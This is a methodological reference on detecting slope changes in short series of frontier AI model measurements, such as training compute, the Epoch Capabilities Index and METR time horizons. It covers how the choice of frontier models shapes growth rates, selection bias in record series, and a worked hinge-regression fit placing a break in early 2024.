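# Detecting trend breaks in short series of frontier AI models, and the case of 2022

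## What a trend break is, and what data there are to find one

A trend break is a lasting change in the line that describes a series of measurements over time. Economists, who usually call them structural breaks, look for them in output and prices. In research on artificial intelligence, the measurements belong to AI models, ordered by release date, and the usual claim is that progress became faster at some point. For example, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the best score on Epoch's index of model ability had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Such claims matter to forecasters because they extend the latest line into the future, and a steeper line moves every forecast date earlier. Trend breaks are hard to detect in this data because only the leading models are relevant, there are often no more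 than one or two dozen of them, and every measurement carries error.

### Growth on a log scale

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor *g* every year follows the curve *y* = *A* × *g*^*t*, where *A* is the starting value and *t* the number of years. On an ordinary chart this curve climbs ever more steeply. Taking logarithms gives

log *y* = log *A* + *t* × log *g*,

which is a straight line with slope log *g*. Steady exponential growth therefore looks straight on a log scale, and the line bends only if the growth rate itself changes.

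Researchers quote the slope in three equivalent forms: orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year, yearly multiple, and doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a slope of 0.7 orders of magnitude per year since 2020 for the computation used to train leading language models. Ten to the power 0.7 is about 5, so training computation grows about fivefold each year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time is 0.301 / 0.7 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The same break can sound moderate or enormous depending on the form used. If the slope doubled to 1.4, the yearly multiple would rise from 5 to 25, while the doubling time would fall by half, to 2.6 months.

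### Slope change, jump and outlier

Suppose an index starts at 100 and rises 10 points a year, with one leading model released each year. In year 4 a model scores 150, but the earlier trend would give 140. Three different things may have happened.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Slope change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 |
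| Jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Single outlier | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 150 | 160 |

After a slope change, the line stays connected but climbs at a new rate, here 20 points a year, so its distance from the old line keeps growing. After a jump, the level stays 10 points higher and growth continues at the old rate. An outlier is one unusually good model (or one bad measurement), and the next model is back on the old line. In year 4 all three rows hold the same numbers, so no statistical method could tell them apart until later models came out.

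### Fitting a line through noise

A model's residual is the vertical distance between its value and the trend line. Least squares fits the line with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the total of the squared residuals. Because the residuals are squared, a model twice as far from the line counts four times as much, so one outlier can shift the line fitted to a short series considerably.

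In the table, a single straight line fitted to the slope-change row leaves an RSS of 186, while a line that can bend in year 3 leaves zero. Allowing the bend lowers the RSS much less in the other rows, from 43 to 33 for the jump and from 82 to 75 for the outlier. The further the RSS falls when the line can bend, the stronger the evidence for a slope change. But allowing a bend never raises the RSS, and in noisy data it almost always lowers it somewhat, so an analyst needs to know how large a fall noise alone would produce.

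A p-value is the probability that a series without any break would show, by chance, at least as large a fall as the real series does. With a p-value of 0.03, about 3 in 100 series without a break would show a fall at least that large. Readers often mistake the p-value for the probability that the trend never changed.

A confidence interval gives a range for a quantity such as a slope or a break date. A 90% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 90% of repetitions. Its width depends heavily on the number of models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that training compute grew 5.3-fold per year between 2010 and May 2024 for models that ranked among the ten largest at release, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. For OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, the estimate is 10.9-fold per year, with an interval of 4.0 to 62.6, which corresponds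 to doubling times from six months down to two.

### Three kinds of series

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and each data point is one model's total. Developers often don't publish this figure, so Epoch AI estimates it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One uses the model's size and training data. For a language model, a common rule is to multiply 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the number of training examples and the number of passes through them. The other method multiplies the chip time used in training by the chip's speed and the share of that speed achieved, called utilisation. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹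 FLOP. When fewer details are available, Epoch AI can infer compute from the model's test results.

The resulting errors are large. Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. The estimate for GPT-4, perhaps the most important model in the series, is speculative. A factor of 31 is 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about two years of growth at the current slope. This is still the longest of the three series. The 2024 analysis used 333 estimates for notable models released since 2010, but only some of these are frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest at release. Epoch AI had only 21 estimates for notable language models from before June 2017.

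**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** measures what models can do. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, is informative only while models score somewhere between hopeless and perfect, and that period is often short. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale with the equation

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* × (*C_m* − *D_b*)).

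Here *C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, α_*b* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these numbers together, using least squares with a mild penalty on extreme values, to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each data point in the ECI is one fitted *C_m*, so it is already a statistical estimate before anyone fits a trend to it.

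The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress, though the slope itself has no meaning in these units. This holds only as far as the assumed S-curve spaces the models correctly. The scores need no logarithm because, at the index's launch, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon described below, so a straight line in ECI already represents exponential growth in the time horizon. Every model needs at least four benchmark results. Because all the scores are fitted together, new results change old scores. Gemini 3 Pro, from Google DeepMind, scored 153.99 in the series behind the speed-up claim and 153.06 in a later file.

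That later file, which Epoch AI published with a comparison of two kinds of model, marks 13 record-setters among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 10 among the rest. When the two groups are combined into one sequence, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), only 18 of the 23 beat every earlier model. The early scores are also the least certain. GPT-4 has 126.2 points, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the next record-holder, almost a year later, is just 0.3 points higher. By 2025 a typical interval is three or four points wide. Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021, but its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns readers to treat estimates from before 2023 with caution.

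**The time horizon** comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as the task's length (for some tasks it has only expert guesses). The AI model makes six attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against task length, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. Analysts plot each model's time horizon as one data point, in minutes or hours of human work, on a log scale.

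The first version of the series had 33 of these points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of them on a larger set of tasks, and METR has since added several newer models. Few of the tasks are still hard enough to measure the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than three doublings. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

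An error common to all models doesn't matter for a trend break, because it shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. Errors that grow or shrink along the series are more serious because they can change the slope. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, identifies a possible source of such errors. For AI models, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, but beyond that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. If models improved at a constant rate, their horizons would therefore rise quickly through that range and then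 more slowly, and the chart would show two slope changes caused by using task length as the measure.

The ECI and the time horizon are also not independent. Ho and colleagues explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon using only their capability estimates. A break that appears in both series is better evidence than a break in one, but not as much better as it would be if the series were independent.

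### Why 2022 is the suspected date

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought language models to the general public, on 30 November 2022. A commercial race followed. Microsoft and Google announced rival products in February 2023, and spending on chips rose sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, compared with about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. These changes give reason to suspect that the trends in the models changed too.

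Developers had already trained, or begun to train, the models released in the first months after ChatGPT, so any effect of the race would appear late in a series ordered by release date, probably in 2023 or after. More chips also need not mean larger training runs, since companies use chips to serve customers too. The ECI has barely a year of shaky estimates before ChatGPT. The time-horizon series goes back to 2019, but before ChatGPT it relies on a few old models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose time horizons METR did not re-estimate in 2026. Only the training compute data include many models from both before and after ChatGPT.

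A real break in 2022 would have to last, so that the models of 2024 and 2025 still lie along the new line. Adding the break would have to improve the fit by more than it would by chance in unbroken series of the same length and noisiness. The break would also have to remain when the analyst changes any one decision. If it disappears when the analyst drops one model or starts the series a year later, it is a result of that decision. Even if the break met all these conditions, its cause would remain uncertain, since much else happened around the same time.

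The decisions come up in roughly this order:

1. Which models count as frontier models, and by what rule.
2. Whether the break date is fixed in advance or found by search, and whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters (scores called AIC and BIC weigh one against the other).
3. How to correct the p-value after a search, given that the best of many candidate dates will fit well by luck.
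4. Whether to estimate the probability of a break directly, by Bayesian methods, and with what assumptions beforehand.
5. Which rival descriptions to compare with a slope change: a jump, a smooth curve, or two kinds of model with a line each.
6. Where the series starts, which unusual models stay in it, and how to allow for measurement error.
7. How many later models to demand before believing in a break near the end of the series.

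## Deciding which models count as the frontier

Researchers have used at least six rules to decide which models belong to the frontier. Each has some merit, but two of them, applied to the same data, give growth rates whose confidence intervals don't overlap.

### Six rules on one list

The table applies all six rules to an invented list of eight models from three companies, released half a year apart. Cedar Lab is a one-off research system, and the two Minis are cheap variants of larger models. Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOP. The bottom row gives the yearly growth from a least-squares line fitted on a log scale to the models that each rule keeps.

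| Model | Year | Compute | Running top 3 | Record series | At least 10% of record | Residual-based | Named flagships | Alder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Birch 1 | 0.5 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Birch 1 Mini | 1 | 0.1 | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cedar Lab | 1.5 | 50 | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Alder 2 | 2 | 10 | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
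| Birch 2 | 2.5 | 60 | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Alder 2 Mini | 3 | 8 | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Alder 3 | 3.5 | 300 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Growth per year | | | 6.3× | 5.1× | 3.5× | 2.4× | 5.0× | 3.7× |

A running top-N keeps a model if fewer than N earlier models used more compute, so it always keeps the first N models. With N = 3, it excludes Alder 2 Mini because Cedar Lab, Alder 2 and Birch 2 all used more. It keeps Birch 1 Mini, by far the smallest model on the list, because only two models came before it. Including Birch 1 Mini lowers the start of the trend line and produces the fastest growth in the table. With N = 2 it is excluded, and growth falls to 4.9-fold. In a database that goes back to 1950, this effect disappears well before 2010, but it matters for a young company or a new benchmark.

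The record series is the same rule with N = 1, so a model enters only by beating every earlier one.

A third rule sets the threshold at a fixed fraction of the record. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, kept models with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder. Alder 2 Mini passes with 13% of Birch 2's compute, while Birch 1 Mini fails with 5% of Birch 1's. Epoch AI later described Lohn's rule as keeping models "within 10%" of the record, which would be far stricter. On the invented list, that version would leave only the five record-setters and raise growth from 3.5-fold to 5.1-fold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run, much the same band as Lohn's, and gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 such models in the coming years (90% interval 6 to 35).

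The residual-based rule comes from Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. It compares each model with its contemporaries:

*z* = (log *C* − *m*) / *s*.

*C* is the model's training compute, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of log compute among models from around the same time. From 2016 on, a model counted as "large-scale" if *z* was at least 0.76. The researchers first marked the large models by eye and then chose the threshold that reproduced their selection. Their appendix gives the time window for comparison models once as 1.5 years and once as two years from the model's date, and Epoch AI later described it as a two-year period. The table uses one year on either side of the model's date.

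If log compute follows a bell curve, 22% of models pass. Here two of the eight do: Cedar Lab with *z* = 0.92 and Alder 3 with *z* = 1.18. Birch 2 set a record but fails with *z* = 0.36, partly because Alder 3 came out a year later and raised the average of Birch 2's window. A model's status under this rule can therefore change after its release. The newest models also have only half a window, which is a problem when looking for a recent break.

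Named flagships are the main numbered releases of chosen companies. The analyst picks them by name, which leaves out Cedar Lab even though it held the record for a year. A one-company series needs no ranking, though analysts often add one to exclude small models.

A single unusually large model also affects each rule differently. Suppose Cedar Lab had used ten times as much compute, 500 instead of 50. The record series would end with Cedar Lab, since neither Birch 2 nor Alder 3 would beat it. Lohn's rule would exclude Alder 2 and Alder 2 Mini. The running top 3 would keep the same seven models, although Cedar Lab's value would still distort the line fitted through them.

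### What the choice does to real growth rates

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of training compute estimated growth of 5.3-fold per year for the running top ten. On the same data, the residual-based rule gave 3.7-fold, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 4.0. The corresponding doubling times are 5.0 and 6.4 months. Over four years, compute would grow about 790-fold at the first rate and 190-fold at the second. Epoch AI now prefers the running top ten, on the grounds that outliers and low-compute models affect it less and that it better matches the company's intuition of what a frontier model is.

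Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found the same difference when they measured costs instead of compute. They compared the running top ten with three other ways of selecting models. Most gave similar trends, but keeping the 20% of models furthest above the compute trend gave flatter growth. They explain that this rule sets an artificially flat floor, which excludes many of the earlier models.

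Some arithmetic shows where the floor comes from. In a bell curve, the models above *z* = 0.76 lie on average 1.34 standard deviations above the mean. A line through them therefore has the slope

slope of *m* + 1.34 × slope of *s*.

If the spread *s* stays constant, the second term is zero and the "frontier" grows at the rate of the average model in the database. In Epoch AI's data, all notable models together grew 4.1-fold per year, and the residual-based 3.7 is much closer to that than to 5.3. A running top-N is not tied to the average in this way, and it can also rise because more developers compete. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred lies 2.5 above it, so a growing field raises the top even if the typical model stays on its old trend. Whether that counts as faster progress depends on what the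 analyst wants to know, but it does for someone worried about the most capable system in existence, whatever the reason for the rise.

The rule for which models count can matter even more for detecting a break than for estimating a slope. Sevilla and colleagues split their milestone models at 2016. Before then, compute doubled every 5.3 months. Afterwards it doubled every 6.7 months for all models together, every 5.9 months for those they classed as regular-scale, and every 10.7 months for the large-scale ones. Depending on which later models are counted, growth slowed slightly, hardly at all, or by about half. The last result compares all models before 2016 with only the largest after it, and it rests on 19 large-scale models, whose doubling time had an interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months. The researchers thought the slower growth might be noise.

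### Why trying several values of N is not enough

Epoch AI checked its preferred rule by repeating the fit for every N from 5 to 20. The slopes ranged only from 5.15-fold per year (N = 11) to 5.44-fold (N = 17). Cottier and colleagues also found similar cost growth for N = 3, 5, 10 and 20. This is evidence that N = 10 is not special, so a break that appears at N = 10 but not at N = 8 is suspect.

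We can learn little about other kinds of rule from the sixteen fits. Every model in the top five is also in the top ten and the top twenty, so the fits share many of their models, including all the most extreme ones. Raising N also mostly adds slightly smaller models at every date. If the tenth-largest model grows at the same rate as the largest, adding it lowers the fitted line without changing its slope. Switching to the residual-based rule does change the slope, because the threshold then rises with the average model.

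The residual-based rule passed a similar test. Sevilla and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.76 to 0.6 and then to 0.54, which raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 26 and then 32. The doubling time rose from 10.3 to 10.7 and then 11.6 months, which corresponds to growth of between 2.0-fold and 2.2-fold per year. They noted that thirteen models, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, could reasonably go on either side of the line, and called the differences small. Each family of rules gives similar results when its own settings vary, but the two disagreed widely when Epoch AI applied them to the same data, so a convincing check has to compare rules from different families.

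The number of models counted as the frontier can also change the breakdown of growth, even when the slope is stable. In a more recent analysis, Epoch AI split the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold per year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training (1.53-fold). Total compute grew 4.2-fold per year. Epoch AI repeated the analysis for the top 5, 10 and 15 models and found no statistically significant differences in these slopes. The largest shift was in the share of growth attributed to additional chips, which was 48% for the top five and 40% for the top ten.

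The official definition has changed too. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defined frontier models as the ten largest at release, and it still did in July 2026. By October the page defined them as the top five. In late November, 138 of the 3,731 models in the database were labeled as frontier. The checks on N suggest that the new definition should barely change the measured growth rate, but it shortens the series, which leaves less data for a break test. Two people who download "frontier models" a few months apart may also be testing different lists.

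### Which models compete with each other

The trend also depends on which models are ranked. Epoch AI's top ten covers every field of AI, from game-playing to vision. When Epoch AI ranked only language models, from June 2017 on, a single line through the running top ten rose about 10-fold per year, nearly twice the rate for the frontier as a whole. The two rates cover different periods, so the choice of models is not the only cause of the difference. Epoch AI's plausible explanation is that language models started small and caught up with the rest of the field, after which their growth slowed. A trend in one field can include a catching-up phase that the overall frontier never went through.

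Pools limited to one company give less precise estimates. Epoch AI kept each company's models if they had ever ranked in its own top ten, and found growth of 5.3-fold per year for OpenAI (2.5 to 10.2), 4.9-fold for Google DeepMind (3.8 to 6.1) and 7.1-fold for Meta AI (4.8 to 10.1). These estimates also depend on which models are assigned to each company. Google DeepMind's series combines models from Google Brain and DeepMind before their merger in 2023, and Epoch AI left out of OpenAI's series a model from a paper published before OpenAI had officially started. OpenAI's first ten models count however small they were, because, like Birch 1 Mini, they had too few predecessors to miss the top ten. Epoch AI considers OpenAI's whole sample more representative than the five flagship GPT models, which gave the 10.9-fold estimate with its very wide interval.

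A series limited to one company's models is better for answering questions about that company. If a laboratory claims to have sped up, including its rivals' models in the test only adds noise.

### The side effects of keeping only records

Most claims about faster capability growth are based on record series, which is reasonable because people care about the best model available. But a record series behaves differently from a sample of measurements.

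A series of record-setting models can only rise. If progress stalls for a year, the series has a gap for that year instead of flat or falling points, and an ordinary least-squares fit gives the gap no weight. A fast half-year with six records adds six points to the fit, while a slow year with one record adds only one.

Luck also helps models get in. Suppose five models are equally good, but each score carries an independent error. The first is a record by definition. The second beats it with probability 1/2, the third beats both with probability 1/3, and so on, so the five will on average set

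1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.3 records,

although nothing has improved. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the five scores will on average be 1.16 standard deviations too high.

In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the uncertainty of a 2025 score is typically a standard deviation of about one point, so if five models were truly tied, the highest score would be a little over one point too high. GPT-4's score is much more uncertain, and the same tie at that level of uncertainty would inflate the highest score by about 3.3 points. Inflation that shrinks over time flattens the early part of the series but not the later part, which can make steady progress look as if it sped up. It may also partly explain why GPT-4's record stood for so long, since an overestimated GPT-4 would have kept better models off the frontier. The joint fit behind the index does make some errors common to all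 models, which reduces the inflation that comes from picking the highest score.

Training compute has the same problem on a larger scale. Among five models of equal size with "likely" estimates (a factor of 10 either way), the highest estimate would on average be about five times too high, equivalent to roughly a year of growth at the frontier. A larger N reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because overestimated models still rank higher than they should.

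Selection also makes the errors dependent on each other. Once an inflated score holds the record, the next entry has to beat it, and a model that does is more likely to have an inflated score itself. Textbook formulas for p-values and confidence intervals assume independent errors, so they are unreliable when applied to records without adjustment.

Sevilla and colleagues warned against fitting trends to record-setting compute for another reason: a few exceptionally expensive projects are likely to dominate the records (two Go-playing systems are the standard example). They still thought the records informative enough to report as a check on their main results.

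More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose the best achievable score rises steadily by 10 points a year, and a chart shows the best score released so far on each day. The chart is on average 5 points behind the best achievable score with yearly releases, and 0.4 points behind with monthly ones. If the industry moves from yearly to monthly releases over two years, the chart rises by about 24.6 points in that time instead of 20, a speed-up of almost a quarter that comes entirely from the change in release frequency. When scores are noisy, more releases also give more chances for a model to set a record by luck.

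### Epoch AI's four ways of preparing the data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with these side effects by preparing each series in four ways and repeating the analysis on each version.

The first, called "SOTA on release" (state of the art on release), includes only models that set a record when they were released. Epoch AI and METR had used it by default in earlier work. The second includes named releases, meaning the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. It keeps these models even if they didn't set a record, so disappointing releases remain visible.

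The other two turn the records into daily values. "Daily max" carries the current record forward until a new model beats it, producing a staircase. "Daily interpolated" draws a straight line on a log scale from each record to the next. On the invented list, Birch 1 held the record with 2 units at year 0.5, and Cedar Lab set a new one of 50 units at year 1.5. At year 1, the daily maximum is still 2, while the interpolated value is 10, halfway between 2 and 50 on the log scale.

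Interpolation removes the lag that made yearly releases look slower than monthly ones, and daily values give every month equal weight however many models came out in it. For the two series made of individual releases, Epoch AI likewise calculated its prediction errors both at each release and on interpolated days, so that periods with many releases would not dominate.

Interpolation has drawbacks. An interpolated value for one day depends on a model that came out later, so nobody could have known it at the time. A sudden jump becomes a ramp as long as the gap between the two releases, which makes it harder to tell from a change of slope. And a thousand daily values calculated from twenty models still contain only twenty models' worth of information, so almost any fluctuation would look significant in a standard test that treated each day as a fresh observation. To allow for this when it tested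 how stable its rankings of rival curves were, Epoch AI dropped whole blocks of 10% of the daily series instead of one value at a time.

Its main conclusions held in all four versions. This makes them somewhat more credible, especially because the results from records and named releases agree. But the two daily versions are calculated from the same records as the first, so a single inflated score would affect all three.

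### What filters the data before any rule applies

A ranking can only include models that somebody has recorded. Epoch AI's compute trends start from its "notable" models, whose criteria have changed. For their 2022 dataset, Sevilla and colleagues required an advance on the state of the art plus at least one sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations. They chose models from 2020 onward subjectively, because it was too early to apply the criteria. Under Epoch AI's June 2026 documentation, a model qualifies if it has any one of the following: more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results, historical significance, or a training cost above a million dollars (or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, if that is more). Staff can also add models at their discretion. In November 2026, the dataset's own page still listed the citation threshold as 1,000.

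Citations take years to build up, so an older model can qualify through them when a recent one cannot. The cost criterion admits expensive models even if nobody cites them, and expensive models tend to use the most compute. For models that come in several sizes, the database also gives priority to the version with the most compute.

The database's coverage is uneven over time. In June 2026 it had 1,801 language models from 2018 or later, 131 from 2010 to 2018, and only 215 models of any kind from before 2010. Cottier and colleagues point out that a running top-N needs only the frontier models to be in the data, while rules based on quantiles or distance from a trend also depend on which lesser models were included. This is a strong argument for top-N. Epoch AI notes that models far below the frontier are less likely to meet the notability criteria or have public documentation, and it can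 take months to add the less prominent ones. When small models are missing, the average for their period rises, which raises the threshold in a residual-based rule but doesn't change the top ten.

Missing data on large models is a problem for every rule. Only 38% of the models in Epoch AI's database had a figure for training compute in November 2026, and the rest could not be ranked. If developers stop publishing compute as their models become larger, the recorded frontier will level off while the real one keeps rising.

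Epoch AI fills some of these gaps with estimates. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP marks the figures for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 as low-precision. It gives no figure for GPT-4.1, only a speculative judgement that the model exceeded the threshold, based on its performance and OpenAI's hardware at the time. Epoch inferred the figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro from its benchmark scores. Inferring compute from scores is reasonable for a single model but risky in a search for breaks. If a better training method raised scores without extra compute, the compute estimates would rise anyway, and a break in capabilities would appear in the compute series as well.

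## Fitting a line with one slope change and dating it

After choosing the models, an analyst has to fit a line that can bend, find the date when it should bend, and decide whether the bent line improves on a straight one enough to justify its extra parameters. The series behind Epoch AI's claim that capabilities progress has sped up contains only 17 models, so readers can follow every step with the real numbers.

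### The hinge formula

A line with one slope change has the equation

*y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − τ).

Here *t* is time, *a* is the starting level, *b* is the slope before the break, and τ (tau) is the break date. The last term, called a hinge, is zero until τ and then grows with the time since τ, so *c* is the change in slope and the slope after the break is *b* + *c*. Because the hinge grows from zero, the line changes slope at τ without a jump.

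The slope-change row in the first table of this reference has *a* = 100, *b* = 10, *c* = 10 and τ = 3. In year 5 the formula gives 100 + 50 + 10 × 2 = 170, as in the table.

If the analyst already knows τ, fitting this line is ordinary regression. The hinge is just another column of numbers next to *t*, and least squares finds *a*, *b* and *c* in one step. An unknown τ is harder because the RSS can have several separate dips as τ moves along the series. The usual solution is a grid search:

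1. List many candidate break dates.
2. For each candidate, calculate the hinge column and fit *a*, *b* and *c* by least squares.
3. Record the RSS.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest RSS, along with its slopes.

Hansen (2015) used this method in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* to ask whether the US economy grows more slowly once government debt passes some share of GDP. He tried 601 debt levels, from 10% to 70% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and the RSS was lowest at 43.8%.

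A grid search is simple and can't miss the best date by more than the spacing of the grid. Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, points out two drawbacks. First, the search becomes slow when the line can bend several times, since 5,000 candidate dates already make about 12.5 million pairs. Narula, Dey and Xie (2026), in *Change-Point Detection via Piecewise Linear Fitting Using MIP*, instead use exact optimisation to find the best combination of breaks. Second, even in a short series with a single break, the final regression treats the chosen date as if it were known in advance, so its standard errors for the slopes can be too small.

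### The fit to 17 record-setting models

Epoch AI started from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last two columns of the table give each model's distance from the best straight line and from the best line with one slope change.

| Release date | Model | ECI | From straight line | From bent line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
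| 8 Dec 2021 | Gopher | 104.03 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| 13 Dec 2021 | GLaM | 109.02 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| 28 Jan 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 109.97 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| 15 Mar 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.62 | +7.8 | +6.4 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.80 | +4.1 | +5.3 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.57 | −5.6 | −1.9 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.25 | −6.1 | −2.2 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.33 | −6.0 | −2.5 |
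| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.32 | −2.4 | +1.0 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.43 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.28 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.03 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 146.76 | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.75 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.33 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | +3.1 | −0.3 |

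The straight line rises 10.9 points a year and has an RSS of 236.8. Most models up to GPT-4 lie above it, the five released from February to September 2024 lie below it, and nearly all the later ones lie above it again, as happens when a straight line is fitted to a trend that bends upward.

Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates, about six hours apart. The best was 8 April 2024. With *t* in years since 8 December 2021, the fitted line is

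ECI = 110.0 + 8.3 × *t* + 7.1 × max(0, *t* − 2.33).

The slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85, and the RSS falls to 138.2. At the launch rate of 5 index points per doubling of the time horizon, the doubling time would have shortened from about 7 months to about 4.

Three models released within eleven weeks of each other (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) account for nine-tenths of the fall in RSS. All three scored about 6 points below the straight line, and adding a bend brings the fitted line down towards them. The case for a slope change in this series therefore depends heavily on how little the record score rose in the year after GPT-4.

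The next table gives the best fit at seven of the possible break dates.

| Break date | Slope before | Slope after | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 216.0 |
| 19 Sep 2023 | 7.2 | 14.2 | 171.6 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 141.3 |
| 8 Apr 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138.2 |
| 24 May 2024 | 8.6 | 15.7 | 140.9 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 158.8 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 180.7 |

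Any date from the end of February to late May 2024 fits almost equally well, with an RSS within about 2% of the minimum. April 2024 is the middle of this range, and the fit does not imply that anything in particular happened that month. The slope ratio is less sensitive than the date and stays between 1.6 and 2.0 throughout the table.

According to an erratum on Epoch AI's page, the original analysis forced the two lines to meet by adjusting the intercept of the second, which made that line fit worse than it could. After a reader's suggestion, Epoch AI fitted both lines together with a hinge instead. The slopes changed by only about 0.1 points a year, and the break date moved from 9 April to 8 April.

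### Keeping the break away from the ends

An unrestricted grid search will test a break just before the last model. The second part of the line then has only one model to fit and can pass exactly through it, so one unusually good release looks like a new trend. Analysts prevent this by trimming, or excluding candidate dates near either end of the series.

Epoch AI searched for a break only between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates. Its earlier analysis of training compute was stricter, requiring at least ten models on each side of the break. Statistical software allows breaks closer to the ends of the series. *Package {segmented}*, the manual for Muggeo's software, gives a default range from the 5th to the 95th percentile (slightly narrower for very short series), with at least two observations on each side. According to the US National Cancer Institute's *New default settings for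 Grid Search*, Joinpoint, a program for finding slope changes in cancer rates, uses a minimum of two observations between the break and each end, not counting any on the break itself.

Applied to the 17 models, these rules allow very different breaks:

| Rule | Earliest break | Latest break |
|---|---|---|
| 10th to 90th percentile of dates | 9 Jan 2022 | 31 Aug 2025 |
| At least ten models a side | none | none |
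| *segmented* default | 13 Dec 2021 | 7 Oct 2025 |
| Joinpoint default | 28 Jan 2022 | 7 Aug 2025 |

The ten-model rule requires at least 20 models, so it would have ruled out the April 2024 break before any fitting. April 2024 is far from both ends under the other three rules, and the choice between them doesn't affect the result.

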